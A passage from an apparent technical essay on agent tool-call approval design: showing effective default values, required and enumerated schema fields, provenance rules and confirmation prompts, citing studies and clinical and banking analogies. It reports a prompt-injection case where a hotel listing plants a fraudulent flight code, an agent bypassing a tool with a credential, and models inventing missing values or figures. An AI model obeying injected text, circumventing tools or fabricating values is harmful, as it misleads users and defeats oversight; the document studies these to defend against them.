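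The tool receives only the call, so it can't determine whether the user or the model chose the volume ID. The host also has the conversation, so it can roughly compare the call's values with what the user wrote. The developer never typed "vol-7f3a", so the host can label that ID as the agent's choice. A simple text search would get some cases wrong, such as failing to match "10:00" to a user's "ten o'clock". When in doubt, the host should attribute the value to the agent, because people have more reason to check a value they didn't supply.

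Today the approval screen might look like this:

```
Run delete_volume?

  volume_id: "vol-7f3a"

[Approve]  [Reject]
```

With the effective values, it could look like this:

```
Delete this volume?
You asked: "Delete the volume left over from
            last month's staging test"

DIFFERS FROM YOUR REQUEST
  Environment    production     setting on this machine

CANNOT BE UNDONE
  Grace period   none           default in the tool
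  Backups        all deleted    cloud company's rule

OTHER VALUES
  Volume         vol-7f3a       chosen by the agent
  Last used      1 minute ago   reported by the server

[Approve these values]  [Reject]
```

The first screen gives the developer no way to discover the mistake. On the second, "production" appears directly below a request that mentions staging.

The labels on the right follow advice about clinical order entry. When the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority published its analysis of default errors, Erin Sparnon advised healthcare providers to consider whether their software lets users easily distinguish data they entered from data the system entered. The Authority based this advice on how the reported errors arose and did not test such labels. A label marking "Wednesday" as the system's choice might have helped the pharmacist who typed 9 p.m. for the man with the blocked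 bile duct.

The labels should be in words. Many forms distinguish pre-filled values by printing them in pale gray, which makes the values that nobody chose the hardest to read.

### Tying approval to the displayed values

An accurate approval screen is of little use if the action can run with other values. After the developer approves, the agent might send a different call, or someone might change a setting on the machine.

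European payment rules address a similar problem. When a customer pays online, the bank may have to verify the customer's identity, for instance with a code sent to a phone. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, explains that for remote electronic payments, this check must be linked to a specific amount and payee. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the regulation that governs these checks, requires the payment company to make the payer aware of the amount and payee, generate a code specific to both, and accept the code only for the amount and payee to which the payer originally agreed. If malicious software changes the payee after the customer has seen the screen, the code no longer matches the payment.

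The regulation doesn't prescribe a particular technology. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possibilities. The regulation can't ensure that payers read what they approve, and a customer deceived by a fraudster can still authorize a payment to the wrong account.

For the volume deletion, the server could store the values from the dry run under a plan ID. When the approval arrived, it would recompute them and stop if any had changed. Alternatively, the host could write every effective value into the final call, so the server would have no defaults to apply. That would work for the grace period, but `delete_volume` has no argument for the deployment environment.

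Under the MCP standard, a server that needs more input can include a piece of text called `requestState` in its reply, and the host sends this text back when it repeats the call. A server could adapt this mechanism by putting the previewed values in the text, signing it to prevent tampering, and comparing those values with the current ones when the host repeats the call. However, the server would have to present the values as a question to the user, and many hosts don't relay such questions.

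With any of these methods, the approval has to come from the person's click, through a channel the model can't use. If the model can write the plan ID into a call by itself, the ID is no better evidence of approval than `confirm: true`.

### A test of four approval screens

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much people benefit from seeing more before they approve an agent's action. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 proposed actions involving e-mail, documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the actions violated a restriction the user had set.

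In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The tool and recipient are permitted and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice data.

The simplest screen showed a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events to state the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

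| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing the same facts better may also have helped, but the evidence for that is weak. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the fourth screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With only 20 people per screen, a few unusually careful or careless volunteers could shift any of these percentages. The 31-point gap between the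 first and last screens is harder to attribute to chance.

With the additional information on the fourth screen, people took about twice as long as they did with the first screen, reported a much higher workload, and approved 103 of 120 legitimate actions instead of 110.

These drawbacks would matter more in ordinary use, where unsafe actions are rarer. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study. Replacing the first screen with the fourth would then prevent about three unsafe approvals, block about 58 more legitimate actions and take nearly five more hours. The change could be worthwhile for deleting databases but not for booking meetings.

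People probably wouldn't behave the same way, though. With the simplest screen, the volunteers rejected 45% of unsafe actions. In Anthropic's test, which put one dangerous command in a session of ordinary ones, testers rejected 13.6%. The tasks were different, but people who expect half of all requests to be bad have more reason to look closely.

The study's simpler screens left out the user's instruction and the agent's earlier steps, not values that software had filled in, so the study didn't test defaults. People would probably also use a displayed deployment environment, but that would need a separate test, such as giving volunteers the same deletions with and without the effective values shown.

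People didn't always reject an action even when the problem was visible. In some scenarios the proposed command alone showed the violation, for example by naming a forbidden recipient. People using the fourth screen still approved 7 of 40 such actions.

The fourth screen also depends on accurate facts. Hossain and colleagues take them from a record of the agent's calls, never from the agent's description. Their design ties each approval to the reviewed arguments and shows when evidence is missing.

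Legitimate work suffered when software could automatically block actions, including those with incomplete evidence. In simulations, one agent completed 83.3% of legitimate tasks when the record was complete, but only 76.7% when it had gaps. If the cloud company doesn't report what happens to the backups, it may therefore be better to show "unknown" and let the developer decide than to block every such deletion.

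### What to put at the top

A complete list of effective values can be very long. In a training exercise from iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a five-line Kubernetes request grew to about 200 lines after the server filled in its values. Few people would read all 200, and those who tried might miss the one that was wrong. Similarly, AHRQ PSNet reports that when most items in an order set are always appropriate, users tend to assume that every item is.

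Payment companies had the same difficulty with batch payments, in which a business authorizes many payments at once. The code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Someone pointed out in a question to the European Banking Authority that one batch file might contain thousands of account numbers. Another question, in the Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, was whether the payer must be made aware of every payee.

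An approval can cover more values than a person can read. If there are 200 lines of values, a host could tie the approval to all of them, so that none can change unnoticed, but display only a few prominently and leave the rest in a list that the user can open.

The values that differ from the request should come first, followed by those with the most serious consequences. Terraform's display already does some of this. It hides unchanged attributes, flags any change that forces it to destroy and recreate a resource, and ends with a count of the resources it will add, change and destroy.

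The order should depend on the call. For a calendar event, the time zone belongs at the top if it differs from the one on the user's phone, and the e-mail notification setting belongs there if the event has many guests. Otherwise, each can stay in the longer list.

Deciding who should choose the consequential values is harder. A tool's developer understands its fields best, but many developers don't even mark which of their tools are destructive. A host could treat every unmarked value as important, but the approver would then face a long list again. A language model could rank the values, but it might miss the same problem the agent missed. Where possible, ordinary code should compare dates, amounts and deployment environments with the request.

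That comparison works only if the request mentions the value. If the developer had just asked the agent to "delete the old volume", the value "production" would not contradict the request. The host would have to put the deployment environment near the top because of the damage a deletion in production could do, and the most useful line on the screen might be the one showing that something had used the "old" volume one minute earlier.

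## Constraining defaults through required fields, limited values and reversible settings

Showing the effective values helps only if the approver reads them. A developer can also design a tool so that certain wrong values never take effect, even if the approver misses them. For the hypothetical `delete_volume` tool, the developer could require the call to name the deployment environment, limit a field to listed values, choose a safer default grace period, or have the host reject values from the wrong source.

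### Required fields

In the original tool, the deployment environment came from a setting on the machine and the grace period from the tool's code. The developer can make both of them required arguments:

```json
"properties": {
  "volume_id":   {"type": "string"},
  "environment": {"type": "string"},
  "grace_hours": {"type": "integer"}
},
"required": ["volume_id", "environment", "grace_hours"]
```

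A leftover setting can no longer send the deletion to production, because the tool doesn't read it. The host can also show both values to the approver, since they are now part of the call.

According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, Claude might omit a field even when it is marked as required, or send the text "2" where the tool needs the number 2. Strict mode prevents both errors. The software converts the schema into a grammar and, as the model writes the call in small pieces, lets it choose only pieces that keep the call valid. The model then can't complete a call to `delete_volume` without specifying an environment.

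The model can still complete the call with an invented value. If the user never mentioned an environment, the model should ask, but strict mode controls only the form of the call. In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) tested nine language models small enough to run on a single graphics card, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 174 biomedical requests that lacked a required value. In the worst case, a model invented the missing value for 62.1% of the requests, and even the setup that did best on the main benchmark did so for 27.6%. A July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Define tools* similarly warned that the company's small Haiku models "may infer missing parameters."

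An invented value is less predictable than a default in the tool's code, and on the approval screen it looks as deliberate as a value the user typed.

AI companies treat optional fields differently. Anthropic's strict mode lets the model omit them, so the tool's code still supplies the default. In OpenAI's strict mode, described in OpenAI's *Function calling*, every field must be required, and a developer makes one optional by also allowing the value null:

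```json
"grace_hours": {"type": ["integer", "null"]}
```

The field now appears in every call, but its default can stay hidden. An approver who sees `grace_hours: null` can't tell whether it means no grace period or the usual one. The developer also has to convert null to a number in the tool's code, because Python applies a function's default only when the argument is omitted.

Some software makes optional fields required without the developer asking. In *Structured Output Strict Tools*, an example from the agent-building kit Agno, the developer's schema for a weather report requires only a location. Agno makes the temperature unit required too before it sends the schema to Anthropic. Either unit is fine for a weather report, but making `grace_hours` required in the same way would replace the developer's default with the model's choice.

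Anthropic's *Structured outputs* suggests making a parameter required if it always has a reasonable default, and having Claude write that default into the call. This reduces the number of optional parameters, which make the grammar much larger and are limited to 24 across all the strict tools in a request. It also lets the approver see the value, but Claude now supplies it and may write a value other than the default.

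OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. In its example, a refund tool has no parameters, and the code supplies the order number. This prevents the model from refunding an invented order, but it can also hide the order number from the user. A host that shows only the call's arguments would ask the user to approve a refund without showing which order it is for.

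### Lists of allowed values

A schema can also list the values that a field accepts:

```json
"environment": {"type": "string", "enum": ["staging", "production"]},
"grace_hours": {"type": "integer", "enum": [48, 72, 168]}
```

The second list rules out a grace period of zero. Setting a minimum of 48 would be more natural, but Anthropic's strict mode accepts lists of numbers and returns an error for schemas with numerical limits.

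Making an agent choose from a list works well against invented names. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent asked about defects at a factory's bonding station. The agent searched for "BOND-1", a station that didn't exist, found no records and reported excellent quality. The real station, S4, had the most defect reports on the line that week. In a test with 72 tool calls, the model made up 43% of such identifiers when it could write any text, and none when it had to choose from a list loaded from the factory's configuration.

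Chethan designed the method and tested it with only one model, and most of the lists had just six stations. A model can also pick the wrong station from a list. For a company with thousands of volumes, a list of every ID would probably be too long. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* gives an overly long list as one reason Claude writes values that aren't on it.

### What happens when the rules exist only in prose

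Most web services don't publish their rules in a form that software can check. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public descriptions of web services. Only 7.5% of the parameters had a list of allowed values, and only 15.2% had any rule that software could check, such as a list, a range or a format. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one rule appeared only in the text for human readers.

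A service can respond to a value it doesn't understand as if nothing were wrong. Li and colleagues sent these four searches to a commercial database of people:

| Seniority | Company size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

The service required "vp" and a comma between the two company sizes. It returned no results for "vice_president", as if no such people existed. When a hyphen separated the sizes, the service ignored them and returned the same number of people as a search without a size. None of the four searches produced an error.

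To find out when this happens, the researchers altered valid calls to services from 27 vendors, for example by swapping in a synonym or changing a number's format. They excluded calls that the services still interpreted correctly. Of the remaining calls, all 111 covered by a machine-checkable rule in the schema produced an error, but 44 of the 61 covered only by a rule in prose failed silently.

The first of these results is less surprising than it looks, because the calls went through software that checked them against the schema. That software belongs to Monid, a company that resells access to many services, and it caught 110 of the 111 errors. A rule in a schema therefore helps only if some program enforces it. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) lists failing to check high-risk values on the server as a common mistake among MCP developers.

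Li and colleagues then gave twelve language models ordinary search tasks. One field, for a person's department, accepted 18 terms, but its description mentioned only one of them, "executive". In all 88 attempts, the models used a term the service didn't accept. Once the schema listed the accepted terms, they made this error in none of 89 attempts.

That result comes from a single field at a single vendor, and no model could have guessed the right terms reliably. Models looking for information security staff tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service's term was "it". For two other fields, whose descriptions gave the values in prose, the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts. Much of the benefit seems to come from simply telling the model the values. The schema also lets software catch the remaining mistakes, and the models still wrote an unlisted value in 3 of 395 calls.

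Agents rarely recovered from a silent failure. Of 94 runs that ended with no results, the agent tried another term in 11, without success. In 41% of the runs it told the user there were no such people, and in 12% it made up a figure.

The researchers tested only services that return data, where an ignored filter produces too many search results. If a service that deletes data ignored a filter, an agent that asked it to delete volumes older than 30 days could delete every volume, including newer ones.

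The study also shows that some models fill in fields they should leave blank. When the search tool had 20 parameters, two models filled in one whose value was unavailable to them, such as the marker for the next page of results, in every call, while five others never did. One model wrote an asterisk in every visible field. Cutting the tool to the three relevant parameters solved the problem, which supports OpenAI's advice not to make the model fill in values that are already known.

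All four researchers list Monid as an affiliation, and the study makes a good case for the kind of checking that Monid's software does. They disclose the connection and have released their code and a record of every call. The count of 721,320 parameters comes from a public directory and doesn't depend on Monid.

### Lists that leave something out

An incomplete list can lead a model to choose a plausible but wrong value. Another service listed only "used or new" for a car's condition, though it also accepted a term for certified pre-owned cars. When Li and colleagues asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for used cars in all 23 attempts. The results looked reasonable, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a mistake. Adding the missing term to the schema solved this problem too.

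For `delete_volume`, a cautious developer might allow only "staging" as the environment, so that an agent can never delete anything in production. If a user asks to delete a production volume, the agent may choose "staging", the only value available. Because the invented service uses the same ID in both environments, the call would delete the wrong data. The tool's description should include an instruction not to call the tool for production volumes, and the host should check that the environment matches the request.

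Case-sensitive code can also undo the protection of limiting a field to listed values. Anthropic warns that Claude may capitalize a listed value differently, even in strict mode. If a tool required extra approval only for the exact text "Production east", a call with "Production East" could skip that approval. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization when comparing values.

### The least harmful default

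Some fields need a default, because few users will answer questions about every setting. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) gives a rule for choosing one, called "fail-safe defaults", which is that a system should deny access unless someone has explicitly granted it. A design mistake will then probably lock out a legitimate user, who will complain. In a system that allows everything not explicitly forbidden, a mistake lets in someone who shouldn't have access, and nobody may notice.

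Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access to data, but the same reasoning applies to other settings. A developer who wanted an immediate deletion and got a three-day delay will see the disk on the next bill. One who expected a delay and got none will find out when the data is gone. The safer schema is:

```json
"grace_hours":    {"type": "integer", "enum": [48, 72, 168],
                   "default": 72},
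"delete_backups": {"type": "boolean", "default": false}
```

The function has to use the same defaults. The cloud company also has to offer a way to keep the backups, or the tool would need to copy them before deleting the volume.

The deployment environment has no safe default, so the developer should leave that field required. Even with staging as the default, which seems less dangerous than production, a user who meant production would lose the wrong data.

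A safe default is easiest to choose when one mistake is much worse than the other, as with weekly and daily methotrexate. With many drugs, however, too little and too much are both dangerous. A compromise may suit nobody. For example, if half of a company's volumes are test disks that developers want to delete at once, and the other half hold customer data that it wants to keep for a week, a default of 72 hours is too long for the first group and too short for the second. The tool could use a different default for each deployment environment, but that would make it harder to predict.

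### How long an undo window should last

A grace period helps only if someone discovers the mistake before the period ends. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour grace period ends on Sunday evening, before most staff are back at work. A 72-hour period gives them the working day on Monday to notice. A company that closes for a week over the holidays would need a longer one.

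The server should enforce the window, because an agent with a suitable credential can bypass the tool and call the server directly, as the PocketOS agent did. The agent also shouldn't have permission to end the window early. Otherwise, an agent trying to free up space might delete a volume and then empty the trash.

Keeping deleted data costs money, and it can conflict with a promise to erase someone's personal information promptly. Some actions, such as giving an injection, can't be undone. Software can hold an e-mail for a minute before sending it so that the user has time to cancel, but delay can also do harm, as it did when a hard stop held up treatment in Philadelphia.

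### Changing a default that people already use

A new default changes the effect of every existing command that omits the value. Suppose a company has a script that deletes a test volume each night and creates a new one. If the developer of `delete_volume` raises the default grace period from zero to 72 hours, the script still runs without an error, but the company now pays to store three days' worth of deleted volumes. Railway made a similar change when it extended its 48-hour window to deletions through its API. Reducing the default from 72 hours to zero would also cause no error but would be far more dangerous, and an approver who had clicked "always allow" would get no new prompt.

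Making a field required causes more disruption at first than changing its default. Every script that omits the deployment environment fails immediately. But the error identifies the script that needs fixing, whereas a changed default produces no error. Agents, however, normally receive the current schema before they call a tool, so instead of failing, an agent would fill in the required field, perhaps with a guess.

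Developers can warn users before changing a default. In 2014, version 2.0 of Git, a program for tracking changes to code, reduced the number of branches that the `push` command uploads by default. Earlier versions had warned users about the change if they hadn't chosen a setting themselves.

The default for strict mode depends on the interface. If a developer doesn't specify `strict`, OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, leaves it off, while the newer Responses interface tries to convert the schema to strict mode. GPT-6 Astra accepts tool calls only through Responses, so a developer who upgrades to it can end up in strict mode without changing the schema, and the model may have to fill in fields it could previously omit. Setting `strict` explicitly prevents an unintended switch. For the same reason, a script that deletes data should state its grace period even when the current default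 is right.

### Rules about where a value came from

A value can be on the list and still have no connection to what the user asked for. Several research groups proposed a further constraint in 2026, which is to accept a sensitive value only if it comes from an approved source. For the volume deletion, the rules might look like this:

```json
"volume_id":   {"type": "string",
                "x-sources": ["user", "list_volumes"]},
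"environment": {"type": "string", "enum": ["staging", "production"],
                "x-sources": ["user"]}
```

JSON Schema has no keyword for where a value comes from, so `x-sources` is an invented one that the host would have to enforce. The volume's ID may come from the user or from a tool that lists volumes, but the deployment environment has to come from the user. If the user asks to delete the volume left over from a staging test, the host accepts "staging" but not "production". If the user says only "delete the old volume", the host accepts neither value and has to ask for the environment.

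Much of this research is about attacks. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, and a hotel listing that contains a hidden instruction to use a fraudulent flight code. The paper's system accepts a flight code only from the flight search results, so it blocks the booking. In one set of tests with GPT-4o, the system cut the success rate of such attacks from 40% to 1%, and the agent still completed 76% of its tasks. The rule would also block a flight code that the model had invented without any attacker.

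The simplest way to find a value's source is to search for the same text. *ToolFence* (2026) labels an argument "user" if it appears word for word in the request, and otherwise names the tool or the model as its source. If a sensitive value such as a recipient comes from the model, *ToolFence* treats this as a reason to block the call unless the request clearly determines the value another way.

A text search can miss a value that the request supports, as with "10:00" and "ten o'clock". She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, give the example of a $1,700 payment for two months' rent at $850. A search can also match a value by coincidence. If a user asked to delete a volume "unused for 72 hours", a search would find support for a 72-hour grace period that the user never mentioned. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) deals with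 such coincidences by tracing each fact the agent needed to arrive at the value.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) proposes treating a sensitive value as untrusted when its source is unclear. It also argues for separate rules for each tool, because the same parameter name can mean different things. A "query" may be a harmless search in one tool and a command that changes a database in another.

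She and colleagues built a guard that uses a language model to run up to three checks before an action that changes something: whether the tool fits the task, whether the values follow from the request or from earlier results, and whether the request has only one reasonable interpretation. For the last check, the guard leaves the proposed action out of the model's input so that it can't bias the answer. This check matters for the volume's ID, because an ID from `list_volumes` has an approved source even if it belongs to the wrong volume.

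The researchers compared the guard with a single prompt that asked a model whether the action matched the user's intention. They averaged the results over eleven models:

| | Single prompt | Guard with three checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs missed, incomplete requests | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Bad runs missed, workplace tasks | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Successful runs interrupted, workplace tasks | 31.2% | 13.0% |

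The guard did much better on requests with missing information than on ordinary workplace tasks. It doesn't check text the agent is supposed to write, such as the body of an e-mail. It cost about one cent per case, compared with 0.3 cents for the single prompt. It took about three seconds even with a fast model.

The interruptions are the larger drawback. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 runs go wrong and the guard performs as it did on the workplace tasks. It would stop about eight of the bad runs and interrupt about 129 good ones, or 16 for each bad run it stopped. The single prompt would stop about seven bad runs and interrupt 309 good ones. Some of the interruptions may have been reasonable, since the researchers counted a run as successful even if the agent had guessed correctly what an unclear request meant.

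Tzanis and Klontzas use a different method to control where values come from. Ordinary code collects candidate values from the request and the schema and adds the option "not specified". A model then chooses among them instead of writing a value itself. If a required value is missing, the agent asks the user for it. The six versions of this agent handled between 86.2% and 93.7% of the 174 incomplete requests correctly. In a few cases, they filled in the missing value with an unrelated one from the request.

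These agents also omit any value that equals the documented default. If a user asked for a 72-hour grace period and the default was 72, the agent would leave it out of the call. An approver wouldn't see the user's choice. If the developer later changed the default to zero, running a saved copy of the call would delete the volume immediately.

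## Asking people to confirm particular values

A schema can't show whether the user meant staging or production. If the request doesn't make that clear either, the host or the server has to ask the user.

Confirming one value is a narrower task than approving a whole command. Asking about the environment directs a person's attention to it, but some ways of phrasing the question are much easier to answer without thinking than others.

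### Four ways to ask about one value

Before it runs `delete_volume`, the host could show either of these screens:

```
Environment: production
[Confirm]  [Cancel]
```

```
Which environment is the volume in?
( ) staging
( ) production
[Continue]
```

A developer can click "Confirm" without knowing the right answer. The second screen has nothing preselected, so the developer has to supply an answer, which the host can compare with the value the call would otherwise use. If the developer picks staging but the machine is set to production, the host should stop.

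Comparing the developer's chosen environment with the command's effective value helps even when the developer is careless. Picking at random exposes about half of the wrong environments, whereas always clicking "Confirm" lets them all through. Random picks would also interrupt about half of the correct deletions, but those are easy to repeat. The host has to ask before it displays the effective values, because otherwise the developer can copy the answer from the screen.

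The evidence for leaving a choice open is mostly indirect. For example, the use of some antibiotics fell after a hospital began requiring a duration. Agrawal, the Chicago pediatrician, told Relias Media that it is generally "problematic" for an order set to open with drugs already selected.

The evidence for typing is better. In the trial by Adelman and colleagues, typing the patient's details prevented more wrong-patient orders than clicking did. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that typing added 6.2 seconds per session at first, but 4.0 seconds for staff who knew the system better. Those staff may have become faster at checking the details or just at copying them.

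Some websites make users type a resource's name before deleting it, as GitHub does for code repositories. This prevents deletion by an accidental click and draws attention to the name. But users can usually copy the name from the same screen, and in the invented cloud service a volume has the same ID in staging and production, so a developer could type "vol-7f3a" correctly and still delete the wrong data. Making the developer type "production" would better test whether they know which environment they are changing, but it wouldn't work if the agent controls the browser and can type the word itself.

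The most labor-intensive form of confirmation is a check by a second person. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. The first nurse shared information that could influence the second for 92.5% of the doses that required a check, and only 36 (1%) got an independent check.

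The required checks averaged 6.4 minutes each and were not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it (0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses may check more attentively when they have their own reason to check, or the nurses who volunteered may have been more careful anyway. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well independent checking works.

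A record of a second check is also little evidence of how well the check was done. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists frequent interruptions and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles.

If a developer sends a colleague the approval screen with the message "just deleting an old staging disk", the colleague will probably expect a staging volume and may not notice if the screen shows a production one. The host could instead ask the colleague which environment the volume is in and whether anyone still uses it. The colleague can check those facts independently, but only the developer knows which volume they meant.

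### Pre-filled answers in elicitation

A Model Context Protocol server can use elicitation to ask the user an open question, or to ask one with a default answer already filled in. Elicitation originally allowed defaults only for yes-or-no fields, and a proposal called SEP-1034 extended them to text, numbers and lists.

Model Context Protocol justifies the change as a convenience. Elicitation lets a tool request details when it needs them instead of taking a long list of parameters at the start, but users then have to enter obvious information by hand. The proposal's example is a tool for replying to e-mail, whose form could presumably open with the recipient and subject filled in. Hosts need about ten lines of code to display defaults, and those that don't support them can ignore them.

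This argument is a good one for e-mail replies, because the pre-filled recipient is nearly always right and people make mistakes when they type addresses by hand. The Model Context Protocol's November 25, 2025 revision lists the change as minor, and the July 2026 version still recommends that hosts pre-fill the fields.

The proposal also states that defaults raise "no new security concerns", for three reasons. Servers still may not request sensitive information, the host still controls what it sends, and users can see the defaults and change them before submitting the form. The first two reasons concern leaks. Only the third can protect against a wrong value, and it depends on users noticing the mistake.

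The official TypeScript kit lets a host weaken even that protection. According to Model Context Protocol's *Capabilities*, a host can turn on a setting called `applyDefaults`, which fills in defaults for fields the user doesn't provide. If the host shows an empty field and the user leaves it empty, the server can receive a value the user never saw, so a form meant to ask for a value has a hidden default. The documentation describes the setting as an extension that isn't part of the standard.

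Developers will also use defaults for tasks other than e-mail. The official Ruby kit introduces them with an example form for configuring a deployment, where a wrong value can affect everyone who uses the software.

### Visible defaults that nobody changes

Doctors could also see and change many of the defaults described in the clinical reports. The phenytoin frequency was on the screen, and failing to change a default was the most common source of error that the Pennsylvania analysts could identify. Baysari points out that a default time gives prescribers the extra task of considering whether to change it.

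Later checks often miss the resulting errors. *The safety of electronic prescribing* (Westbrook, Baysari and colleagues, 2013) reviewed orders from 629 admissions to two Sydney hospitals. The ordering software had contributed to 493 errors, and staff had detected only 66 of them (13.4%) before the researchers did. Staff had found three of the 11 errors that could have been serious.

These figures include menu mistakes as well as defaults. The researchers reviewed the charts every day, so staff might have caught more errors later, and hospital pharmacists visited the wards only during weekday business hours. Still, most of the wrong values went unnoticed even though other people could read the orders. Westbrook and colleagues estimated that the two systems prevented more errors than they caused, 220 compared with 78 per 100 admissions.

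The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) describes a similar mistake with a payment. In April 2024, a Citigroup employee had to enter transactions totaling $280 on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field opened with 15 zeros already in it, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't. A second employee checked the transaction and missed the error, and the bank credited the client's account with $81 trillion. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the payment posted. The bank reversed the payment several hours later, and no money left the bank.

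Anyone who read the amount would have seen that $81 trillion was unreasonable. The zeros were visible and editable, so they would have met the conditions in SEP-1034.

These cases don't show how often people overlook visible defaults, because nobody reports the ones they correct. A visible default is also better than a hidden one. But the option to change a value can't replace a question about it when a mistake would be serious. For `delete_volume`, the server can simply omit the default from its form:

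```json
"environment": {
  "type": "string",
  "title": "Which environment is the volume in?",
  "enum": ["staging", "production"]
}
```

The server should also list the field as required. Even then, a host might show the choices in a drop-down menu with the first one already selected, because the standard doesn't prescribe how forms look. A developer who clicks "Submit" would then choose staging without meaning to.

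Model Context Protocol bars servers from collecting payment credentials through forms. The server must instead send the user to a web page, so that what the user enters doesn't reach the host or the model. A reply of "accept" from the host means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server has to check separately whether the user completed the payment.

### Which values to ask about

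Open questions and typing take effort, so a host should save them for values that matter. It should first check how the value relates to the request. If the call contains the same value the user stated, the host shouldn't ask again. The user would probably repeat the value even if it was wrong, as the San Francisco doctor would have repeated 160. If the call contradicts the request, the host should always stop and ask.

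That leaves values the user never mentioned. The host can rank these by expected loss:

expected loss = *p* × *H* × (1 − *r*)

Here *p* is the chance that the value is wrong, *H* is the harm if the mistake stands, and *r* is the chance that someone notices and reverses it in time. Suppose a developer tells an agent to "delete the old volume", and an office manager tells another agent to "pay Harris Plumbing $480 on Friday." With invented figures, the values that neither of them mentioned might rank like this:

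| Value | Chance it is wrong | Harm if wrong | Chance of reversing it in time | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: environment | 2% | $100,000 | 0% | $2,000 |
| Deletion: backups | 10% | $5,000 | 0% | $500 |
| Deletion: volume ID | 3% | $10,000 | 0% | $300 |
| Payment: account number of a new payee | 2% | $480 | 20% | $7.68 |
| Payment: account number of a saved payee | 0.05% | $480 | 20% | $0.19 |
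| Payment: currency | 0.1% | $150 | 80% | $0.03 |

The table omits the deletion's grace period because it does no harm by itself, but it determines whether anyone can reverse the other mistakes. With no grace period, the three deletion values have a combined expected loss of $2,800. A question that catches 80% of wrong environments would reduce that loss to $1,200. A 72-hour grace period that also covers the backups would instead reduce it to $280 without asking the developer anything, if someone noticed 90% of mistakes in time.

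If the developer had mentioned a staging test, as in the original example, "production" would contradict the request and the host wouldn't need the formula.

The manager specified the amount and date of the payment, so the host needn't ask about them. If the agent took the account number from an e-mailed invoice, the host should ask about it, because the e-mail could be fraudulent. The manager should enter the last four digits from an earlier invoice or a phone call to the plumber, since copying them from the same e-mail wouldn't show that the number is genuine. If the bank will ask the manager to verify the payee anyway, the host can skip this question.

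The size of the payment matters too. For a $48,000 payment, the expected loss from a wrong account number would be about $19 even for a saved payee.

### A daily budget of prompts

A question that takes five seconds to answer costs about eight cents in time for someone who earns $60 an hour. If it catches half of the wrong values, it is worth asking whenever the expected loss is more than about 17 cents. A host that counted only the time spent answering would therefore ask about the account number for every routine payment.

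But frequent prompts may also make people less attentive to the important ones, as Anthropic's test with paid testers suggests. A company could therefore limit prompts to, say, five per person per day. The host can't pick the day's five most important values, because it has to decide whether to prompt for each one before the agent has issued the day's later commands. It could instead use a threshold based on previous days. If about five values a day had an expected loss above $5, the host would prompt for any new value above that amount. That would include the new payee but not the saved one.

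On some days, the agent will need to ask more questions than the budget allows. If the developer asks it to clear out twelve old volumes, the table calls for 36 questions. Asking all of them would encourage careless answers, but stopping after five would leave most of the volumes unprotected. The host could ask once which environment all twelve should be in, keep the backups by default, and have the developer pick the volumes from a list with nothing ticked. If questions remain, it should hold the affected deletions until the developer has time to answer. If the budget runs out every day, that is a sign that the tools need better defaults.

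The weakest part of this calculation is *p*, since few companies know how often their defaults are wrong. A host could record how often users change a pre-filled value, but this would underestimate *p* because people leave wrong defaults unchanged. Occasionally asking an open question, even about values below the threshold, would give a better estimate.

Wang and colleagues recommend a similar approach for whole actions, in which the software runs low-risk actions automatically and asks about risky ones. They cite an experimental system that stopped every targeted attack in its tests and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%. They write that none of the 21 products they surveyed had adopted that kind of screening, although Claude Code's auto mode works similarly.

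### Confirmation in existing software

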